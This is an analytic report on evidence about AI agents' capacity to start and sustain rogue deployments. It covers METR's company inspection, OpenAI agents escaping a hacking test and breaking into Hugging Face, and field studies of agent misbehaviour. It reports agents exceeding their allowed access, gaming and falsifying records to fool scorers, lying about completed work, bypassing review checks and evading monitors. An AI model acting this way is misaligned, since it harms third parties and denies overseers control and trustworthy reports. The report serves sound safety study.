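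Secure AI Now reports that on METR's hardest tasks, 16% of the runs that seemed to succeed involved cheating. For instance, an agent that was supposed to make a program faster disabled the timer. When METR made one programming task hard enough, Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. The 16% is a share of apparent successes, so it leaves out failed attempts to cheat, which the 80% includes.

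Companies report much lower rates in their own documents, mainly because agents seldom cheat on tasks they can do honestly. Newer models are not reliably better, though. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for its predecessor.

METR also collected 44 incidents of agents overreaching or deceiving people, but it knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious actions to gain long-term power. This finding bears most directly on T, the chance that a system able to take control tries to. An agent that takes extra computing power to finish a task has no obvious reason to keep it afterwards. But it has still learned to treat a limit as an obstacle, and a more capable agent with a longer task might take much more.

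METR gave little weight to propensity tests or staged demonstrations of bad behaviour. METR's *Notes* describes a later study, from November 2026, that supports this caution. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the study's 19 alignment tests from its 36 capability tests, often because the setting looked fake. The lack of power-seeking in real work is better evidence, but only to the extent that somebody would have noticed any that occurred.

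### Opportunity

Agents often had the same permissions as the employees they worked for, and METR knew of no company with strict rules on human oversight of the agents' actions. This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect organisations to give each system only the access that its task requires. These four companies know more than almost anyone about how agents misbehave, and they still found broad access too useful to give up. Anthropic and OpenAI did guard model weights more closely, requiring two people to approve any access.

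METR also learned enough about how each company had built its most capable model to conclude that none could carry out the long reasoning that hard tasks require without writing it in a chain of thought. A monitor that reads this text therefore has a good chance of seeing a plan before the agent acts on it. The companies told METR that they had not deliberately trained the reasoning to look legible. Such training could make the text look clear without making it an accurate account of the model's reasoning.

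Monitoring systems had caught many cases of real misbehaviour, but their quality varied. Rein, who spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile model, could disable or fool them with modest effort. Unlike any current model, he could keep notes that nobody monitored. If the monitors had covered his notes too, they would have caught him almost immediately. He estimated that Anthropic would catch a hostile Claude within a few days, or weeks at most, because the model would have to take very many actions to achieve anything important. Staff could then find and reverse most of the damage.

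### What "robust" means

METR concluded that internal agents "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity to start small rogue deployments", but that "they did not have the means to make them highly robust".

A small deployment here means one with roughly as much computing power as one employee can use. In the gap Rein found at Anthropic, this was enough to run about one copy of a frontier model. A deployment is robust to the extent that it survives people's attempts to find and end it.

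| What the deployment has to withstand | METR's judgement for February and March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Casual oversight by the employee using the agent | Agents could plausibly hide a small deployment |
| An active investigation by the company | Agents could not hide a deployment of significant scale |
| A high-priority effort by the company to shut it down | Agents could not keep such a deployment running |

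Hiding from an investigation falls under D, and surviving a shutdown falls under S. The wording, quoted in Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced*, leaves open whether a small deployment could stay hidden while people were looking for it, and it presupposes that they are looking. A company investigates only when something has made it suspicious, so D includes the chance that an investigation starts.

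METR's "plausibly" does not give a probability either, since METR did not estimate how often agents would start a rogue deployment. It also did not report finding one. The conclusion is good reason to reject the view that current agents could not start one, but it gives no rate to put in place of T.

The reassuring half of the conclusion depends heavily on the agents' clumsiness. To last for weeks, a rogue agent would have to understand what was monitoring it, keep its passwords working and start backup copies. It would also have to make the billing records, the computer logs and its own written reasoning all fit an innocent story. Suppose that it needs 200 suspicious actions and that each carries a 2% chance of detection. The chance that the company detects at least one is

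1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%.

If the agent became ten times better at hiding each action, the chance of catching it would fall to about 33%, even if the company's defences stayed the same. These numbers are invented, and they assume that each action gives the company an independent chance to catch the agent. But a flaw in the monitoring that hides one action may well hide the next hundred, which would make the company less likely to catch the agent than calculated.

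For this reason the report only weakly supports the view that D and S will stay high as agents improve. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months unless companies strengthened their alignment, security and monitoring. Better judgement and stealth would make rogue deployments more robust and change the report's conclusion, as would a new kind of model that could do its hardest thinking without writing it down. Narrower permissions and monitors that cover everything an agent does would make rogue deployments less robust.

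A company could test this directly by letting a few staff plant a harmless rogue deployment, run by an agent, without telling its security team. How long the team took to find it and remove every copy would be evidence about both D and S. Rein's exercise measured how well a skilled human could evade the monitors, and his estimate of days or weeks was a judgement that nobody has tested in this way.

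### The limits of voluntary inspection

METR did not need the companies' approval to publish the report, though it had needed approval for some earlier evaluations. Any company could still leave the exercise without explanation until it had approved the private information METR wanted to include, and METR would not announce that it had left. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. Companies could also remove or anonymise private information about themselves, and METR pointed this out only where it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

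METR acknowledges that it depends on good working relationships with these companies and that this affected its choices. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on the main assessment. METR still stands by its conclusions.

These pressures make some of the findings more believable than others. No company would want METR to report that its agents could start a rogue deployment, so METR is unlikely to have reported this to please the companies. They would be glad to read that such a deployment would not last, so that finding deserves more caution. METR may also feel some pressure in the opposite direction, because it raises money to study the dangers of AI and so has some reason to find them. According to The Indian Express'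 *How do you measure an AI boom?*, its money comes mainly from philanthropies, while AI companies give it free computing credits but no cash.

Ajeya Cotra, who led the report with her METR colleague Hjalmar Wijk, later set out a standard for this kind of work in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She writes that outsiders will generally have to trust that evaluators are not lying, but should be able to see enough evidence to judge the scientific questions for themselves.

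From August to October 2026, METR studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and saw data on unreleased models. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other AI developers. That may be true, but readers have to take the conclusions largely on trust.

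Companies also still decide whom to let in and on what terms. Anthropic gave METR employee-level access in October, while OpenAI set narrower terms for METR's investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face. Secure AI Now wants Congress to make such inspections compulsory. That would stop companies from withdrawing silently, but it would not provide the inspectors needed. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that METR struggles to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

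### The verdict after March 2026

METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, but by early December it had not published a second report on the four companies. METR's *Updates* instead lists work on one company at a time. For example, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring, and in October Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed the discussion of misalignment in Anthropic's August risk report. They worked only from Anthropic's document, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing.

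The agents have improved a great deal since the inspection. METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes in half of its attempts. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated this measure with much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). They found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The same article reports that METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months. At that rate, they would have grown more than fourfold between the end of the inspection and early December.

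Cheating, which METR classifies under motive, has made this measure of means harder to interpret. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model's time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure reliable, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

Models' judgement still lags behind their coding. In the November tests, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor was not surprised.

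Data from ordinary work inside the companies suggest the same unevenness. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models. A rogue deployment would need such software, although an agent could often use the company's existing software.

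In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue that METR's charts greatly exaggerate what agents can do in practice. He estimates that agents reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. This unreliability is a serious problem for an agent trying to do weeks of covert work without a bad mistake. It matters less for starting a small deployment, which takes few steps and which thousands of agents could try.

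The time available to strengthen defences may also be shrinking. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at nearly twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also estimated that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up.

On this evidence, agents at these companies can probably still start small rogue deployments, and more easily than in March unless the companies have closed the gaps. Whether they could now keep one running is much less certain. The November results on judgement are a reason to doubt it, but designing an evaluation and scoring an argument are poor tests of the ability to hide from an investigator. More direct evidence had come in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems.

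## The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking someone without authorisation.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra had led METR's inspection of the four AI companies, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and chain of thought.

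### A test with impossible tasks

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent gets a program with a specified weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a secret piece of text, the *flag*. OpenAI uses the test to measure how well its models can hack, so it had turned off safeguards that its products normally have.

ExploitGym's creators estimate that in 30 to 40% of the programs, the specified weakness does not let anyone reach the flag, and 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. The instructions still limited agents to the specified weakness and included a warning that any other approach would fail. An agent with an impossible task could therefore pass only by cheating.

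From 7 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which ran for days. Each was supposed to work alone on an isolated virtual computer without internet access, but they all installed software from the same internal service. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible found it could leave short notes on this service and used them to ask for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 that no model had solved.

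About 95% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

The agents organised themselves quickly. One with a lot of computing time left took over the notes of the agent that had started the message board and began handing out work. When Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random, nine had received assignments traced back to this coordinator. Agents also set up mailboxes and rules for vetoing each other's plans, though the veto rules did not always work well. One agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when nobody replied. Some agents began signing their messages cryptographically after one accidentally impersonated another.

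The attack is mostly evidence about A, the chance that a system is able to dominate. Karnofsky argued that AIs could be dangerous simply because there are many of them, and in this attack copies of a model pooled their work even though OpenAI had tried to keep them apart. Wijk and colleagues think that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved some of what the group did, even if it had run for a very long time.

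### Fooling a scorer

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without solving it. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks. But some had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and reject any flag they had not obtained through the specified weakness.

OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, but the agents spent days trying to get past one. Breaking into another company did not raise their scores.

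The agents tried to swap the programs they had to attack for easier ones, falsify the records of their actions, and interfere with the scoring. They also wanted to know how the scorer worked, and some thought Hugging Face might hold records of earlier attempts at similar tests. On 10 July, an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online and shared them with the other agents.

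Early on 11 July, agents used this access to make a Hugging Face server reveal internal credentials. About eleven and a half hours later, they were running their own commands inside the company's systems. They eventually ran commands on 41 server processes, read some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that they altered the company's public models or datasets. The company reconstructed about 17,600 separate actions, according to its technical account quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

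About 700 agents took part. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' records, and 66 in getting credentials or shared infrastructure more generally. The main reason was the scorer for about 60 of the 100 agents and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators did not check these classifications in detail, and the two main reasons overlap, since an agent might want old records to learn how the scorer worked.

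The agents mostly had their answers already, and kept going because they wanted to deceive whatever was checking their work. OpenAI (2026) at first described the attack as a search for test solutions. The difference matters because an agent that only wants answers can stop once it has them.

### What the agents knew

The agents often wrote that they were breaking the rules. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This was misbehaviour in the sense used here, because the agents knew they were acting against their instructions.

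Some agents held back. One proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the other agents for consent. A second agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security), and the first complied. Both were using computers that agents had broken into. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also describes agents that called the attack unethical and refused to join. Such agents were a small minority. Of 533 agents already using the message board when the attack began, more than 90% soon took part, though some only briefly.

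No agent tried to warn a human. A search of all 1,300 transcripts found between three and six in which an agent considered doing so. Some of these agents decided that reporting was not their job, and others saw no obvious way to report and didn't look for one.

The agents may have acted as they did partly because they took orders from one another. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate in some settings, and the models did not reliably distinguish an authorised request from a message left by a stranger. In one case, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission.

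Agents also took risks for the group. An agent that tested a way to cheat often risked crashing its own computer or failing its own task. Some agents looked for others that had little computing time left and pressed them to volunteer for these tests. One volunteer tried to force its computer to restart and never posted again, and the others warned everyone not to repeat the experiment.

These sacrifices were often smaller than they sound. Many volunteers had already seen the calculated flag and believed the scorer would fail them for it, so they thought they had little to lose. The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment cancelled its own after estimating that it would do more harm than good. But Wijk and colleagues also found agents sharing useful discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and noticed none trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing.

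### Falsified transcripts

In at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, an agent falsified part of the record of its actions. The agents had found a way to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests of the method. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST". They saw no agent use the method to hide anything important or manage to change an earlier part of its record.

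The true share could be higher because good falsification would be hard to detect, and the investigators found cases that their own search had missed. At least 20% of the agents wrote that they were interested in tampering with their transcripts in some way.

The agents were almost always trying to fool the automated scorer. They also often planned how to get past automated security checks, but seldom wrote about hiding from people. The clearest exceptions involved Hugging Face, such as when one agent submitted malicious code to the company with a harmless-looking description.

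An agent that learns to falsify records for a scorer could use the same method against a human investigator, so such falsification is relevant to D, the chance that people detect an attempt. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the records its graders and monitors ultimately receive. This is hard to reconcile with the falsified output in the transcripts it gave Wijk and colleagues, unless its monitors use a different record.

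One encouraging result for D was that the agents did not try to falsify their chains of thought, where they described their cheating quite openly. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but suggest that OpenAI's policy of trying not to train on this text may have left the agents unconcerned about who reads it.

### The limits of the investigation

The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. Up to the second visit, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI later estimated to contain roughly 30% of the activity related to the attack. The final set covered a little over 90% of the activity on the message board. They learned only on the third visit that agents had actually falsified their transcripts, so a report written after the planned two days would have left this out.

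OpenAI limited the examiners to the period from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded what the agents had done in training since May and a later attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI and the examiners agreed on seven questions, none of which covered how well the safeguards had worked, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

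OpenAI could also remove information that was not public. It limited the investigators to 30 word-for-word quotations from the chains of thought, compared with more than 100 in their private report, and removed details of how the main model was trained and used. The investigators state that they disclosed any other removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

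They needed that access because many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, far too long for three people to read. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, did most of the reading. It wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When it summarised the malicious code that had the harmless description, it did not make clear that the description was deceptive.

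Wijk and colleagues did not notice the model lying to them, but are not confident they would have noticed if it had. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans is therefore the least trustworthy, because an overly sympathetic reader would tend to miss such deception. The number of messages and the dates of the intrusion depend much less on the model's judgement, and both can be compared with Hugging Face's own records.

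### Whether the agents were trying to take control

These agents could not have taken lasting control from humanity, so the incident does not directly measure T, the chance that a system able to do so would try. The agents wanted to pass a test, and none of the motives that Wijk and colleagues or OpenAI describe was lasting control.

The attack shows that agents will collect passwords, take over computers and break into a company without being asked, if they think this might help with a task. Their goal was very modest, but some agents still began to look for access and credentials that might be generally useful to the group, as the usual argument for expecting AI to seek power predicts. People who doubted that real agents would behave like this should raise their estimate of T.

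How much they should raise it depends partly on whether the agents would have kept what they took. Many were willing to risk ending their own runs, which one would not expect from a system that values its own survival. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. The investigators don't know why, but suspect that something outside the agents' control ended their runs. The attack then faded. On 13 July some of the remaining agents noticed that their Hugging Face passwords no longer worked, but agents also resumed attacking OpenAI's own software service that day and gained administrator access to it.

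The agent that started the message board left detailed notes for its successor. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access to the service that had hosted the board. The group's access could therefore outlast any single agent, even if none of them aimed for lasting control.

The rate of misbehaviour is also hard to state. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000 agents, at most 6% used the message board and at most 3.5% joined the attack. Among those already on the board, over 90% joined. The low figures are weak evidence of restraint because many of the other agents had tasks they could solve, or never found the board.

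A rare tendency can still be enough when there are many copies that influence each other. Suppose that each agent has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting something like the message board, and that OpenAI runs 30,000 independent agents. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

The numbers are invented, but they show why testing one agent at a time could give a misleadingly low estimate of T.

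The agents' behaviour also depended on their training and instructions. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded this kind of conduct. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time, but the website had no way to set the time. The agent took control of the computer it was using, changed the time, and received a reward. Attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model.

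After the incident, OpenAI tested how often agents taking ExploitGym attacked systems they were not supposed to touch. With the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold. This suggests that a company can greatly reduce such behaviour, at least in situations it has thought of, but it doesn't show that the model's aims were any different.

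The training example fits poorly with Narayanan and Kapoor's story of the robot that stole paperclips, because OpenAI's training rewarded something close to the theft. OpenAI discovered this only when it looked back after the attack.

The incident does not settle the question about METR that did best in the forecasting experiment, because nobody has shown that the agents could evade deactivation. They acquired resources effectively, but they stopped when OpenAI shut them down.

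### Eight weeks of warnings

The dates below come mainly from OpenAI. Day 0 is 11 July, when the agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Day |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet; around this time, a team at OpenAI sees an agent doing so | −46 |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the ExploitGym agents; they advise that the test need not stop | −14 |
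| 5 July | A second alert follows an outage; OpenAI cuts off the agents' access and rebuilds the affected service | −6 |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume | −4 |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 0 |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks the agents out | 2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack, without knowing whose agents were responsible | 5 |
| 19 July | A third alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests | 8 |
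| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack | 9 |
| 23 July | OpenAI reports all workloads of the model family shut down | 12 |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model | 14 |

OpenAI had its first sign of trouble about six and a half weeks before the break-in, and 54 days before the alert that led it to stop the tests. After the break-in, OpenAI took nine days to realise that its own agents were responsible, three more to shut down the model family, and another two to stop training. It had missed a version of the model, which it found and shut down on 29 July.

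People at OpenAI noticed something wrong three times before the attack, and on 27 June they identified the test and the improvised message board. But the staff who handled the outage on 5 July did not know about the board or understand its importance. They fixed the weakness they had found, and agents were back on the internet within about a day of the tests resuming. OpenAI admits that it should have acted sooner on some of these signals.

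This makes it hard to say where D ends and S begins in the formula. D was high if it means that someone notices a problem, but it was low until 19 July if it requires that a person with the authority to act understands what is happening. The second meaning is more useful for estimating the risk of a takeover, because an alert doesn't stop anything unless someone acts on it.

Hugging Face did better, detecting the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring. The last agent action it recorded came about 58 hours after the first leak of internal data. The company then used an open-weight model to analyse the attack because commercial models refused to process the attackers' commands. Its success in stopping the agents is only a limited test of S, because the coordinating agents had already gone when it locked the rest out.

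OpenAI connected its agents to the attack partly by luck. On 17 July, it had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The alert two days later came from suspicious activity on OpenAI's own systems and was unrelated to Hugging Face. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI then found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files, asked Hugging Face to cancel them, and learned that it already had because the attacker had used them. Hugging Face had also found traces of OpenAI's systems in its own investigation, so it might have made the connection without this exchange.

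Even on 19 July, when OpenAI responded quickly by the standards of ordinary office work, the agents had time to take much more. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and OpenAI began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert, and gained administrator access to a cluster of OpenAI's research computers.

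METR had judged in the spring that agents could not hide a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active investigation. The July agents were not clearly a rogue deployment, because OpenAI had started them, though it did not know what they were doing. They also made little effort to hide from people, so the delays are a reason to lower one's estimate of D for agents that do try to hide, unless companies have since improved their monitoring.

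### The monitor that was not running

OpenAI already had monitors that read chains of thought, and used them on many training runs and on most of the coding agents its staff worked with, but it did not run them on these tests. According to OpenAI, the monitoring system it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team to the early activity more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

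This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. A day would also have been plenty of time to stop a test. But OpenAI made this calculation after the incident, when it had already improved its monitor specifically to recognise the kinds of behaviour it found there. Monitors usually do well on cases their designers have studied. ExploitGym also requires agents to hack, so a monitor has to distinguish forbidden hacking from a large amount of permitted hacking, without raising so many false alarms that staff begin to ignore it.

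Someone would also have had to act on the alert. Staff received one on 27 June but let the test continue. OpenAI now expects responders to pause an activity after a severe alert unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If staff had followed that rule in June, they would probably have stopped the agents two weeks before the attack, without needing a new monitor.

To find out how much D and S have improved, OpenAI would need to test the new system on misbehaviour its designers have not seen, without warning the staff who answer the alerts. The agents in the test should also have some reason to keep their plans out of their chains of thought, which the July agents never tried to do.

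## Whether misbehaviour in deployed systems is detected

The number of cases people catch is a poor guide to D, the chance that they detect an attempt in time, unless they also know how many they missed. A company that catches 50 misbehaving agents in a year may have caught nearly all of them or one in a hundred. If the count rises, agents may be misbehaving more or people may be looking harder.

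### Estimating the unseen cases

Ecologists have a similar problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and see what share of a second catch is marked. This method, called *capture-recapture*, also works on lists of incidents.

Suppose that a monitor finds 40 cases of misbehaviour and customers report 30, and that 12 cases are on both lists. The monitor found 12 of the customers' 30 cases, or 40%. If it finds 40% of all cases, its own 40 cases must be 40% of the total:

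total = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

The two lists contain 58 different cases (40 + 30 − 12), which leaves 42 of the estimated 100 unseen. When the overlap is this small, chance can change the estimated total a lot. It would be 150 with 8 cases in common and 75 with 16.

The calculation assumes that a case on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second list. That is rarely true of misbehaviour. An agent that deletes a customer's files will probably set off the monitor and make the customer complain, while an agent that quietly skips a check may do neither. The next table shows how much this can matter when there are really 200 cases, of which 40 are easy to find.

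| | Real cases | Monitor finds | Customers find | Both find, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 40 | 24 (60%) | 18 (45%) | 10.8 |
| Hard cases | 160 | 16 (10%) | 12 (7.5%) | 1.2 |
| Total | 200 | 40 | 30 | 12 |

The totals are the same as before, so the method again estimates 100 cases, 42 of them unseen, but 142 are actually unseen. If the two detectors specialise in different kinds of case, they overlap less and the estimate comes out too high. Cases that neither detector could find do not affect the estimate. An agent's attempt to gain control would probably be one of those or one of the hard cases.

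This method might suit two real lists, one from OpenAI and one from the research lab Transluce. In September 2026, OpenAI was reviewing what its agents had done on the internet during training and testing, while Transluce looked for traces of the same activity from outside. KSAT's *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) reports that on 25 September OpenAI disclosed unexpected contact with the websites of the US securities regulator and the Census Bureau. On the same day, Transluce reported a failed attempt to hack a website of the Education Department, apparently by OpenAI's agents. If the two organisations compared their full lists, they could estimate how many such contacts neither had found. The estimate would probably be too low, because clumsy attacks are easier for both to spot.

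### Cases that users notice

For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London searched posts on X from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 for AI misbehaviour in ordinary use. They define *scheming* as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what an AI's developers or users want. They also counted behaviour that was only covert or only in conflict with those wishes, such as open disobedience.

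Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI and a problem and contained a screenshot or a shared conversation. An inexpensive AI model discarded the clearly irrelevant ones and kept 183,420. These posts had only passed a deliberately loose first screen, and most turned out not to be credible evidence, although the paper's abstract calls them transcripts. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each post out of 9. Only 895 reached the threshold of 5, and removing duplicates left 698 incidents. Of these, 516 scored exactly 5, which means the evidence was clear but partial, minor or open to some doubt.

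The only incident that scored 8 involved an agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post attacking him. The agent's owner later released its instructions, and they did not call for anything like this.

Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Posts that passed the first screen rose only 1.7-fold, so more talk about the subject does not explain the whole rise. Greater use of agents might explain all of it. If people ran 4.9 times as many agents in the last month as in the first, each agent was no more likely to misbehave. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and also that users may have become better at documenting what they saw. These explanations cannot be told apart using posts on X, because nobody knows how many conversations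 went by without incident.

The method also favours conspicuous failures. Nobody could overlook the agent that deleted a production system holding two and a half years of students' work, or the one that kept deleting a user's emails after several commands to stop. Deception reaches the list only after it has failed, because users do not post about deception they have not noticed. One agent, asked to start Claude Opus, could not do so and pretended to be Opus for seven hours before it confessed. Grok described a non-existent review process, with ticket numbers, for months.

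Some entries also rely partly on the AI's admissions when a user confronted it. These are weak evidence, because chatbots tend to agree with accusations.

### Rates from complete coding sessions

A collection that includes sessions with and without misbehaviour can show how often misbehaviour occurs, as well as the number of cases. One group of researchers had Claude Opus 5 judge 8,600 real coding sessions from the public dataset SWE-chat and from the group's own work. They looked for *monitor evasion*, in which an agent weakens or skips a check on its work without permission, and *overselling*, in which it misleads the user about what it has achieved. They found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%.

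In one severe case, an agent was working on a project that required a human reviewer to approve changes. It removed the requirement, merged its own work and put the requirement back. In another, the tool that an agent used to ask its user questions broke and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent made up all sixteen answers and recorded them as the user's decisions. The user found out when they saw a list of choices they had never made.

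An AI judge makes mistakes in both directions, and when the behaviour is rare even a few false alarms matter. Let r be the true rate, s the share of real cases that the judge flags, and f the share of innocent sessions that it wrongly flags. Then

flagged share = r × s + (1 − r) × f,

and so

r = (flagged share − f) / (s − f).

If the judge catches half of the real cases and raises no false alarms, a flagged share of 1.9% means a true rate of 3.8%. If it also wrongly flags 1% of sessions without misbehaviour, the true rate is about 1.8%. The researchers worked mainly to avoid false alarms. They read flagged sessions themselves and had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argue against each severe finding, so their 1.9% is more likely to be too low than too high for these sessions. The figure may not hold for coding in general, since SWE-chat is not a random sample of coding sessions. The researchers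 also warn against comparing models, because each worked on different tasks.

These percentages measure how often agents misbehave, which is closer to T than to D, although none of the behaviour was an attempt to gain lasting control. When agents skipped checks, they usually reasoned that the change was too small to need them. The same sessions also include the user's later messages, so researchers could estimate a detection rate by counting how many of the severe cases the user objected to. This count would be a minimum, because some users would notice only after the session had ended.

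### Monitoring inside the companies

Developers have more evidence than posts or donated sessions, because they can monitor every agent their own staff use. According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026), OpenAI's monitor reviews about 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic, with a delay of about 30 minutes. At Anthropic, automated layers filter the traffic, and people read about 30 summaries a week.

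The 99.9% figure measures coverage, and a monitor that reads every session can still miss half of the misbehaviour. The remaining 0.1% could also matter a great deal if it contains the riskiest work, and OpenAI was not running its monitor on the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. A half-hour delay leaves time to reverse a bad change to some code, but an agent in Palisade's experiments needed only about that long to copy itself to another machine.

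Researchers at Oxford University and the organisation SaferAI warn in an analysis that companies tend to remove monitoring rules that have never caught real misbehaviour, according to Help Net Security. A rule may catch nothing because the misbehaviour never happens or because agents misbehave without triggering it. Removing the rule makes sense only in the first case, but the company's records look the same in both.

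OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the layers of monitoring that the company had built by October 2026. Probes read a model's internal activity, an AI reviewer examines what the agent did, and further agents investigate anything suspicious before people respond. OpenAI tests the system on simulated attacks and on recorded incidents, which are the easier test because someone has already caught each one.

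An agent can also disable monitoring by mistake. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a case inside OpenAI in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack. The agent took this to include security notifications and switched them off. It was probably trying to obey, so this may not be misbehaviour, but the effect on D is the same.

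### Incidents during tests

Companies and governments disclosed several more serious incidents in the summer of 2026, but these happened in tests. Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures (OpenAI, Anthropic, And Now AISI)* reports that none of the events disclosed between 21 July and 4 August arose in ordinary commercial use. Testers often remove safeguards to see what a model can do, so the rate of incidents in these tests cannot be used to estimate the rate in products.

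Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests and found three incidents, in which its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The search missed a fourth. At best, it caught three cases out of four, and four cases are far too few to estimate a detection rate, since a search that catches only half of all cases would still find at least three out of four about 31% of the time. A useful rate of misbehaviour would divide by the number of tests that had a live internet connection by mistake, not by all 141,000, because an agent in a properly isolated test cannot attack an outside organisation.

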